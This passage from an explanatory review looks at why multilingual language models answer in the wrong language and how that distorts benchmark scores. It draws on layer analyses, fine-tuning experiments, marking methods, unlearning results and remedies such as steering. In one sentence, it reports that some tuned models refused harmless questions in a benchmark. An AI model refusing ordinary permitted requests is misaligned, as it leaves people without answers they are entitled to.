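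This share was above half for 65% of language pairs with Aya-23 and 78% with Llama. It reached 91.1% for Spanish to Marathi with Llama. English accounted for 48.5% of the correct outputs in earlier layers in Llama and 30.7% in Aya-23, and most of the others were in widely used languages.

The method makes it easy for the earlier layers to succeed, because it counts one correct word in any of dozens of languages at any of several layers as success. Bafna and colleagues also limit their claim to word translation, since a correct but unfinished answer to an open question is much harder to recognise.

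The hypothesis explains poor answers better than it explains English ones. For a model to drift into English, the correct English word would have to survive to the final layer. But when the models had to produce Marathi, the correct words in other languages disappeared in the last layers, and correct Marathi words usually didn't replace them, so the models typically gave a wrong answer rather than the correct English word.

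#### Evidence from the last layers

The Llama 3 study used a variant of the logit lens to compare correct answers with ones that switched language. In both groups, English tokens led in the early and middle layers. In the last few layers, the expected language overtook English when the next token was correct, but not when the model switched language.

Some of this is true by definition, because the study sorted the answers by whether the final token was in the right language. The more informative result is that changing the activity of just 100 neurons, mainly in the last layers, substantially reduced the switching.

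*LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) mapped the process in Qwen-3-32B, a tuned model. English was the most probable language in the earlier layers whatever the language of the question, and the probability of the expected language began to rise only after layer 55. From about layer 6 to layer 55, questions with the same meaning in different languages had very similar representations.

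Writing the instructions in English while leaving the question in its original language prevented the late recovery. On MMLU, the share of answers in the question's language fell from 45.2% to 8.4%, while accuracy rose from 51.8% to 60.5%. The model could evidently solve a problem without controlling the language of its answer.

By contrast, in Bloom-7.1B, a smaller version of the BLOOM base model, English never had a probability above about 0.1 at any layer when the whole prompt was in another language. Even so, only 68.0% of Bloom's MMLU answers were in the right language, and only 29.5% when the instructions were in English. A model can therefore answer in the wrong language without having English-like middle layers. However, Bloom's accuracy was only 15.8%, and a language detector may have misread some of its poorer outputs.

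Tamo and colleagues then tuned only the last two layers of Qwen and the last layer of Bloom. On mathematics questions with English instructions, the share of Qwen's answers in the right language rose from 6.8% to 98.6%, slightly higher than when they tuned the whole model. The last layers can therefore control the output language. This doesn't prove that the fault started there, because all of the model's output passes through those layers, and changing them could correct an error from any earlier layer.

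### Tuning on English alone

Fine-tuned models also drift because of the language of their tuning examples. Li and Murray attribute this to the model representing different languages too similarly. They fine-tuned a small version of mT5 on English data and measured the cosine similarity between its representations of sentences with the same meaning in different languages. The similarity generally rose during training.

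Representing different languages similarly helps when the right output is the same in every language. A model that represents "I am happy" and "Je suis content" almost identically can learn from English examples to label both as positive. In summarisation, however, the right words almost always differ between languages. If the part of the model that generates text received identical representations of an English and a French input, it would have no information about which language to use.

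Li and Murray found that similarity correlated with performance at about 0.9 on two classification tasks and at −0.33 to −0.39 on three writing tasks. The negative correlations are fairly weak, but when they chose the training checkpoint with the lowest similarity instead of the one with the best English score, the overlap of Chinese stories with reference texts rose from 20.3 to 26.4.

Tamo and colleagues found high similarity in the middle layers even when later layers produced the right language, so high similarity can't be harmful everywhere in a model. The problem is more likely to be similarity that persists until the model selects a word.

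Li and Murray report in their abstract that adding a second language to the fine-tuning data cut accidental translation by 68%. The figure seems to come from a title-writing test in which they measured a language detector's confidence in each language.

| Fine-tuning data | French test: German | French test: French | Spanish test: German | Spanish test: Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German only | 67.7 | 20.5 | 73.6 | 18.8 |
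| German and English | 15.2 | 76.2 | 14.9 | 78.4 |
| German and Chinese | 9.8 | 88.2 | 11.2 | 86.4 |

With Chinese added, confidence in the right language rose by about 68 percentage points in both tests. If the 68% figure comes from this result, it is a gain in percentage points, not a proportional reduction. The proportional reduction, measured by confidence in German, was about 85%. All versions had the same number of training examples, so extra data can't explain the improvement.

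The model tuned only on German drifted into German, even though English was the most common language in mT5's pretraining data. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning language can determine which language a model drifts into.

#### Cohere's tuning experiment

Marchisio and colleagues tested the same idea on a much larger model, Command R Base. English-only tuning lowered the model's average monolingual pass rate, although it raised the rate in some languages.

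| Language of the request | Base | After English examples | After English preferences as well | After examples in several languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 94.9% | 54.1% | 54.4% | 99.7% |
| Turkish | 92.0% | 64.0% | 51.0% | 96.8% |
| Hindi | 81.0% | 59.6% | 46.0% | 100.0% |
| Italian | 74.0% | 96.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| Indonesian | 72.2% | 89.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Chinese | 68.1% | 82.0% | 78.5% | 97.0% |

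English examples made the model much worse in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, but better in Italian, Indonesian and Chinese. One plausible explanation is that the examples led the model to answer requests, where the base model had sometimes translated them or continued into another document, but also led it to answer in English. Whether the examples helped in a given language would then depend on how often the base model had failed to answer in the first place. The pass rates can't confirm this, because they don't distinguish a translated request from an English answer.

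English examples also raised the cross-lingual pass rate from 1.1% to 78.3%, probably because the model learned to follow English instructions, including those about which language to answer in. Preference training after the English examples lowered the monolingual word-level pass rate from 96.2% to 90.9%. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that preference training may make common words from its training data less probable, and rare or unwanted tokens more probable, but they didn't test this.

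English-only tuning can't explain a base model's errors, but pre-training could have a milder version of the same effect if the text included many chatbot transcripts, most of them in English.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations can be true of the same output. If a base model treats a Spanish question as a phrasebook entry, English will score higher than Spanish in its last layers, and the first English token will probably rank highest. The logit lens would show the layers where this happens but not the cause. However, the explanations predict different results when researchers change the training text, the tuning data or the decoding.

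| Proposed cause | Change to make | Expected result if the cause is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a translation page | Remove translations from the pre-training text | The base model rarely translates requests |
| Unlucky sampling | Switch to greedy decoding | Nearly all the unwanted English disappears |
| English-like middle layers | Pre-train mostly on Chinese, but keep the translations into English | Drift goes to Chinese |
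| Language of the tuning data | Tune copies of one base model on different single languages | Each copy drifts into its own tuning language |

Li and Murray's German results fit the prediction about tuning data, and the Qwen and beam search results show that unlucky sampling is not the only cause. The other two tests remain open for accidental translation.

*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained with and without bilingual documents. Removing these documents lowered translation scores by 56% and cross-lingual question answering scores by less than 10%, and had almost no effect on understanding and reasoning. Adding translated sentences back restored most of the ability to translate. The study measured only requested translation, so it doesn't show whether bilingual documents also cause accidental translation.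 Giving the same models bare questions and counting how often they translate them would test this directly.

Another test requires no training. An evaluator could put different Spanish headings above the same Spanish question, such as "Quiz de geografía" (geography quiz) or "Frases útiles para viajeros" (useful phrases for travellers), and compare the likelihoods of the Spanish answer and the English translation. A general preference for English should raise the translation's probability about equally under each heading. If the base model is inferring the type of document, the translation should be much more probable under the travel heading.

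## How wrong-language answers distort multilingual benchmarks

When a model answers a Spanish question correctly in English, its score depends on the marking method. Suppose a test asks in Spanish for the capitals of Australia and the United Kingdom, and the reference answers are "Canberra", which is the same in both languages, and "Londres". The model answers each question correctly in an English sentence.

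| Marking method | "The capital is Canberra." | "The capital is London." |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference | Wrong | Wrong |
| Search for the reference inside the answer | Right | Wrong |
| Judge model told to ignore language | Right | Right |
| Judge model told to require Spanish | Wrong | Wrong |

This problem never comes up under likelihood scoring, because the model only ranks Spanish candidates and doesn't write anything. It also doesn't come up when the answer looks the same in every language. The mathematics benchmark MGSM checks only the final number, so a solution written entirely in English gets full marks if that number is right.

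In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) instructed their judge model not to lower a score because an answer was in a different language from the one requested. The model still agreed with human reviewers less often on answers in another language (74.3%) or a mix of languages (70.2%) than on answers in the requested language (81.5%).

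A judge can even reward a base model for failing to answer. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) used a judge to grade the truthfulness of models in English, Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. The base models usually scored lowest in English, even though they know it best, because their answers were informative in English but often uninformative in Spanish, Catalan and Galician. An uninformative answer can score well on truthfulness because it makes no false claims. By the same logic, a base model that merely translated the question could get a good score.

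### Two models and 1,000 questions

The marking method can decide which of two models comes out ahead. Suppose model A knows the answers to 700 of 1,000 Spanish questions and writes 30% of its responses in English. Model B knows 600 answers and writes 2% of its responses in English. Assume that each model is equally likely to switch to English whether or not it knows the answer. Model A's results are then:

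| Model A | In Spanish | In English | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 490 | 210 | 700 |
| Wrong | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

A leads 700 to 600 when correct answers in any language count, but B leads 588 to 490 when answers must also be in Spanish. A would stay ahead under the stricter rule only if it wrote less than 16% of its responses in English.

The result also depends on the assumption that language and correctness are independent. An evaluator who publishes only the totals, 700 correct and 700 in Spanish, leaves open how many answers were both. If c answers are correct and s are in Spanish, out of N, the number that are both lies between these limits:

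max(0, c + s − N) ≤ correct and in Spanish ≤ min(c, s)

Between 400 and 700 of model A's answers meet both conditions, compared with between 580 and 600 of model B's. Either model could therefore be ahead, and only counting those answers can show which one is.

Accuracy is unlikely to be completely independent of the language of the answer. In a trivia test by Yeom and colleagues, models answered non-English questions more accurately when asked to reply in English. The advantage was 8.3 percentage points overall and 13.5 points among responses that were actually in the requested language. The judge had a list of alternative answers only in English, which may have raised the English scores. If A's English answers were 13.5 points more accurate than its Spanish ones, its number of correct Spanish answers would fall from 490 to about 462.

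### Two real cases

Tamo and colleagues gave Qwen-3-32B, a tuned model, French MGSM questions with the surrounding instructions in English. It answered 59.6% correctly, but only 7.6% of its responses were in French. At most 7.6% of the responses could therefore have been both correct and in French, and at least 52% were correct but in another language. The usual MGSM score does not measure which language the model answers in.

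When the whole prompt was in French, accuracy rose to 72.8% and the share of responses in French rose to 31.1%. The instructions affected both results, so neither score measures the model alone.

Reference matching can also produce the opposite error, making a model appear to know nothing. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found this in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, a study of further training meant to make a model forget particular information. They invented profiles of 40 people and wrote seven questions about each one in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean. They trained tuned models on the answers until recall was almost perfect, then used only the English questions to try to make the models forget some of the profiles.

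Afterwards, Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered almost everything in Chinese. The table shows the results for the profiles the model was supposed to forget and those it was supposed to remember. ChatGPT judged whether each answer contained the right information, regardless of language.

| Language of the question | Forget: exact match | Forget: judge | Remember: exact match | Remember: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
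| English | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| German | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Russian | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Korean | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The model could still produce a good deal of the private information in Chinese, even though the exact matches alone for the forgotten profiles make it look erased in four languages. The zeros for the profiles it was supposed to remember are a warning sign, because English-only unlearning should not have erased those too.

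Hwang and colleagues suggest that the training made the English answers less probable, and that the model could satisfy the training objective by giving the same answers in Chinese. The tuned Llama 2 showed almost no such switching, while the tuned Llama 3.1 switched to Spanish on English questions. The data set was small and the training unusual, so the study is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, but it clearly shows that a model can score zero entirely because of the language it answers in.

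### Is the output language part of the task?

Some researchers count an answer in the wrong language as a failure. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025) argues that accuracy alone overestimates a model's multilingual reasoning, and proposes a joint score for N questions:

joint accuracy = (1/N) · Σ (correctₙ × languageₙ)

Each term is 1 if the response meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. In the invented example, A's joint accuracy is 49.0% and B's is 58.8%. Joint accuracy is the natural measure for a finished product, since someone who reads only Spanish can't use an English answer.

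Others treat answering in the right language as a separate skill. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that most of the mistakes models made on multilingual benchmarks came from faulty reasoning or missing facts, and few from misunderstanding the language. It recommends testing language ability with benchmarks designed for that purpose. On this view, marking a correct answer wrong because it is in English hides the model's knowledge and makes it harder to tell what the model lacks.

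The case for scoring an answer's language separately from its correctness is stronger for base models, because their output language is easy to change. A single demonstration made Command R Base answer most cross-lingual requests in the right language. A score that mostly reflected the prompt would mislead a developer who wants to know whether a collection of web text taught a model more facts.

Models often answer a question correctly in one language but not in another, though. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) tests models on questions about local topics in 31 languages and on the same questions in English. Of the questions they answered correctly in at least one of the two languages, even the best models answered only 46% correctly in both. A correct English answer is good evidence that a model has learned a fact, but weaker evidence that it could state the fact in Spanish, so Model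 A's 210 correct English answers shouldn't simply be added to its Spanish score.

The disagreement over how to score wrong-language answers is mostly about what the score is for. A buyer choosing a Spanish chatbot needs to know how often it answers correctly in Spanish, while a developer comparing base models also needs to know how often the answers are correct regardless of language. A benchmark can serve both by publishing a two-by-two table of correctness against language.

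### What the remedies change

Most remedies for wrong-language answers change the test conditions, the model or the scoring, so scores with and without them measure different things.

#### Templates and demonstrations

The simplest remedy is to use a prompt template in the target language. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, noticed that tuned models often answered in English, so they wrote instructions in each language that asked for an answer in that language only. Each prompt ended with that language's equivalent of "Answer (in English):". This is a sensible way to test factual knowledge, but it doesn't test whether a model would infer from a Hindi question that the user wants a Hindi answer.

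Translating the template can also make results worse, but the effect depends on the model. Urdu instructions made most of BLOOMZ-3B's outputs unreadable, while Tabassum and colleagues found that the same change raised the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B-IT, another instruction-tuned model, from 55.4% to 56.9%.

Demonstrations work better for base models but can make comparisons with tuned models unfair. Hupkes and Bogoychev gave each base model five demonstrations and the tuned models none, then scored the answers by exact match.

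| Model | Base, five demonstrations | Tuned, no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.9% | 21.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21.6% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.7% | 2.5% |

Tuning probably didn't remove most of what Qwen knew. Hupkes and Bogoychev attribute part of the difference to tuned models that refused harmless questions or didn't follow the required format. The demonstrations probably helped the base models give one short answer in the expected form. They also showed the models which language to use, as a translated URIAL prompt does.

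#### Language-aware decoding

Software can also block tokens in the wrong language as the model writes, as the Language Confusion Gate does. This leaves the weights unchanged, but it can have a large effect on a base model's answers. Recall the invented model that gives the English translation of the question about Australia a probability of 0.90, "Canberra" 0.06 and "Sídney" 0.03. Removing the English translation and rescaling the rest gives:

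P(Canberra | not the English translation) = 0.06 / (1 − 0.90) = 0.60

The chance of a correct answer rises from 6% to 60% although the model hasn't changed. Like likelihood scoring, the filter measures which answer is most probable under the model once the evaluator has ruled out English. But it can't ensure that the model answers, because the model's most probable non-English output might be another Spanish question.

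#### Steering

Steering changes a model's internal activations while it writes. In *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) describe a method that starts with the same sentences in many languages. For each language l and layer i, they average the model's activations to get a vector v. They then subtract the average across all languages, which should remove most of the sentences' content and leave what is particular to the language:

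r(l, i) = v(l, i) − average of v(·, i) over all languages

When the model should answer a Spanish question in Spanish, the software adds a scaled copy of the Spanish vector to the activations at every layer. When the model should answer a German question in French, the software adds the difference between the French and German vectors. A second version, ReCoVeR+, also learns an adjustment from 4,400 example exchanges.

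The results below are for the tuned Llama 3.1 8B on simple factual questions. An answer counted as correct only if it was also in the expected language, so the accuracy figures measure both factual correctness and language choice.

| Method | Same language: line-level pass rate | Same language: accuracy | Other language requested: line-level pass rate | Other language requested: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
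| No steering | 94.5% | 64.4% | 33.1% | 16.6% |
| LSI, an earlier steering method | 95.7% | 52.8% | 33.4% | 13.8% |
| ReCoVeR | 93.8% | 61.3% | 93.7% | 25.4% |
| ReCoVeR+ | 95.8% | 62.1% | 91.4% | 40.6% |

The language score isn't enough on its own. LSI slightly raised the pass rate when the question and answer were in the same language, but lowered accuracy by 11.6 points. When the user requested another language, ReCoVeR greatly raised the pass rate, but accuracy rose far less. When the requested language was English, 98.7% of the output passed the language check, but only 34.9% of the answers were correct. ReCoVeR+ reached 53.1% accuracy, so weak English can't explain ReCoVeR's low score. The steering itself may have interfered with the content of the answers.

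In one example, the user asked in German which star is closest to Earth and requested an answer in French. Without steering, the model answered in German that it was Proxima Centauri. With ReCoVeR steering, it correctly named the Sun, in slightly ungrammatical French. Steering therefore changed the content of the answer as well as its language.

Sterz and colleagues tested only tuned models. A base model steered towards Spanish would probably translate fewer questions into English, but it might still continue a Spanish question with more questions. Its score would also depend on the added vectors, which is a problem when comparing base models.

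Fine-tuning changes a model even more. When Tamo and colleagues tuned the last two layers of Qwen-3-32B to keep it answering in the right language, its accuracy on the French questions with English instructions also rose, from 59.6% to 86.0%. The training examples included worked reasoning in the question's language, so the later score is a poor guide to what the original model would have scored if it had answered in French.

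#### Translating answers before marking

An evaluator could translate every answer into the reference language before grading it. This requires no change to the model or prompt, and it would give credit for many correct answers written in English. But the score would no longer reflect whether the model answered in the right language, so the evaluator has to record each answer's language before translating it. Fluency grades would also partly measure the translator's work.

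Translation errors can also make a correct answer wrong. Datta and colleagues found that some systems translated the company name "Future Shop" into Hindi as "shop of the future", so a search for the correct name would fail. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) includes a maths question that a model reasoned about in English, although the question was in another language. In the question, someone sends two letters to each of several people, but the English reasoning treated this as two letters in total. A similar error during marking could turn a correct explanation into an incorrect one.

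GPT-4o sometimes answers a request instead of translating it, as the work on translating Just-Eval showed. This adds a further risk when evaluating base models. If the base model only translated the question into English, such a translator could answer the question itself and make a complete failure look like a success.

### Short answers and language detectors

Any rule that requires answers in Spanish needs a way to recognise Spanish, and short answers often contain too little text to identify their language. Yeom and colleagues had people check 972 responses from nine tuned models.

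| Language of the response | Share |
|---|---|
| The requested language | 61.4% |
| Another language | 15.4% |
| A mixture | 9.5% |
| Impossible to tell, such as a single option letter | 12.7% |
| Empty or a refusal | 1.0% |

The share of responses in the requested language is 61.4% if unclear ones count as failures and 74.1% if they count as successes. An automatic check that treated short strings as neutral agreed with the reviewers on 85.6% of responses, but it rarely detected responses that mixed languages. Hwang and colleagues ran their detector on overlapping sequences of three to six words because it was unstable on one or two words.

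Detector errors can change a ranking if one model writes shorter answers than another. Suppose model B answers in single words and the detector wrongly labels 20% of its Spanish answers as another language. Only about 470 of its 588 correct Spanish answers would then count. If model A writes full sentences and the detector makes no mistakes on them, A keeps its 490 correct answers and wrongly ranks above B.

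Some published figures are hard to interpret. On XQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a passage, Tamo and colleagues gave Qwen-3-32B Spanish passages with English instructions. Its answers scored 65.4% for overlap with the Spanish references, but a language detector identified only 1.6% of its responses as Spanish. English answers would rarely match Spanish references so well. Perhaps the model surrounded Spanish phrases with English reasoning, or the detector misread short names and dates.

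### Machine-translated test sets

Many multilingual benchmarks are translated from English, so a low score in Spanish may also be due to a badly translated question. In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) studied how much translation errors affect scores. They machine-translated four tests into as many as 198 languages and compared the results with those on existing human translations.

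The differences were small on average, though the paper reports them as below 1.5 points in one place and about 2.6 points in another. Languages also ranked similarly by difficulty, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Some individual gaps were larger. For example, the tuned model Aya-101 scored 8 points lower with machine translation on a story-completion test in Basque, Burmese and Russian.

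In all four tests, models only chose among fixed options, so the results can't show how machine translation affects the language a model writes in. If an unnatural Spanish question resembles text from a page of translations, a base model might be more likely to continue in English, but the study didn't test this.

For written answers, Hupkes and Bogoychev found that every model's average score was 2% to 34% lower on machine-translated tests than on human-translated ones. The order of the models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.97). Machine-translated tests therefore seem acceptable for comparing models' average scores, but less so for deciding which language needs more work.

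Translated questions may cover the wrong topics, which is a bigger problem. Scores on questions translated from English differed by up to 22 points from scores on questions written locally in the same language, though the models again ranked in the same order.

Human translations also need checking. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found errors in the human-translated benchmark MGSM, including a "Tuesday" that had become "Thursday". Most models inferred the intended day and solved the problem anyway. Yeom and colleagues checked 144 items from MMMLU, a professionally translated version of MMLU, and found major defects in 38. In some, fractions in the answer options had become dates. Because of these defects, Yeom and colleagues treat the measured gap of 19.8 points between English and Hindi questions as an upper limit on the effect of question language.

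The marking method affected that gap even more. Using their judge model instead of simply checking the chosen option would have shrunk the gap to 3.8 points, because the judge accepted many wrong choices.

### What to publish

These problems suggest what an evaluator should publish with a multilingual score for a base model:

- the exact prompt, including headings, stop strings and the language of every demonstration
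- the decoding settings, the length limit and any language filter or steering
- the expected language of each answer, the language detector and the treatment of names, numbers and very short answers
- the number of responses that were correct, in the expected language, and both, for each language separately
- the number of responses that didn't attempt an answer, including translated requests
- results without demonstrations, and results from likelihood scoring
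- the source of the questions and the method of translation
- a comparison of the automatic marks with those of fluent speakers on a sample of responses.

The last item matters most when a model judges the answers, and checking that judge in English alone would not be enough. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judge models in 25 languages and found poor consistency between languages, with an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), judge and human labels differed by more than 5% in six of ten languages.

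Here is what the main results might look like for a base model on 1,000 Spanish questions. All the figures are invented.

| Prompt | Correct, Spanish | Correct, English | Wrong, Spanish | Wrong, English | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 220 | 60 | 130 | 40 | 550 |
| URIAL, demonstrations in three other languages | 480 | 90 | 330 | 60 | 40 |
| URIAL, demonstrations in Spanish | 560 | 10 | 390 | 5 | 35 |

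With the bare request, the score is low mostly because 550 responses don't answer. Both URIAL prompts lead to 570 correct answers, so the Spanish demonstrations improved the choice of language but not correctness. A single score of 56% wouldn't show either fact.

Suppose that likelihood scoring with four options per question gives 670 correct choices. This isn't directly comparable with 570 written answers, because guessing alone would produce about 250. If the model knows k answers and guesses evenly among the options for the rest, then:

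k + (1,000 − k) / 4 = 670, so k = 560

The corrected figure is close to the 570 correct written answers. A corrected figure of 800 would have given the evaluator reason to suspect that the prompt was still preventing the model from writing correct answers it could otherwise produce.
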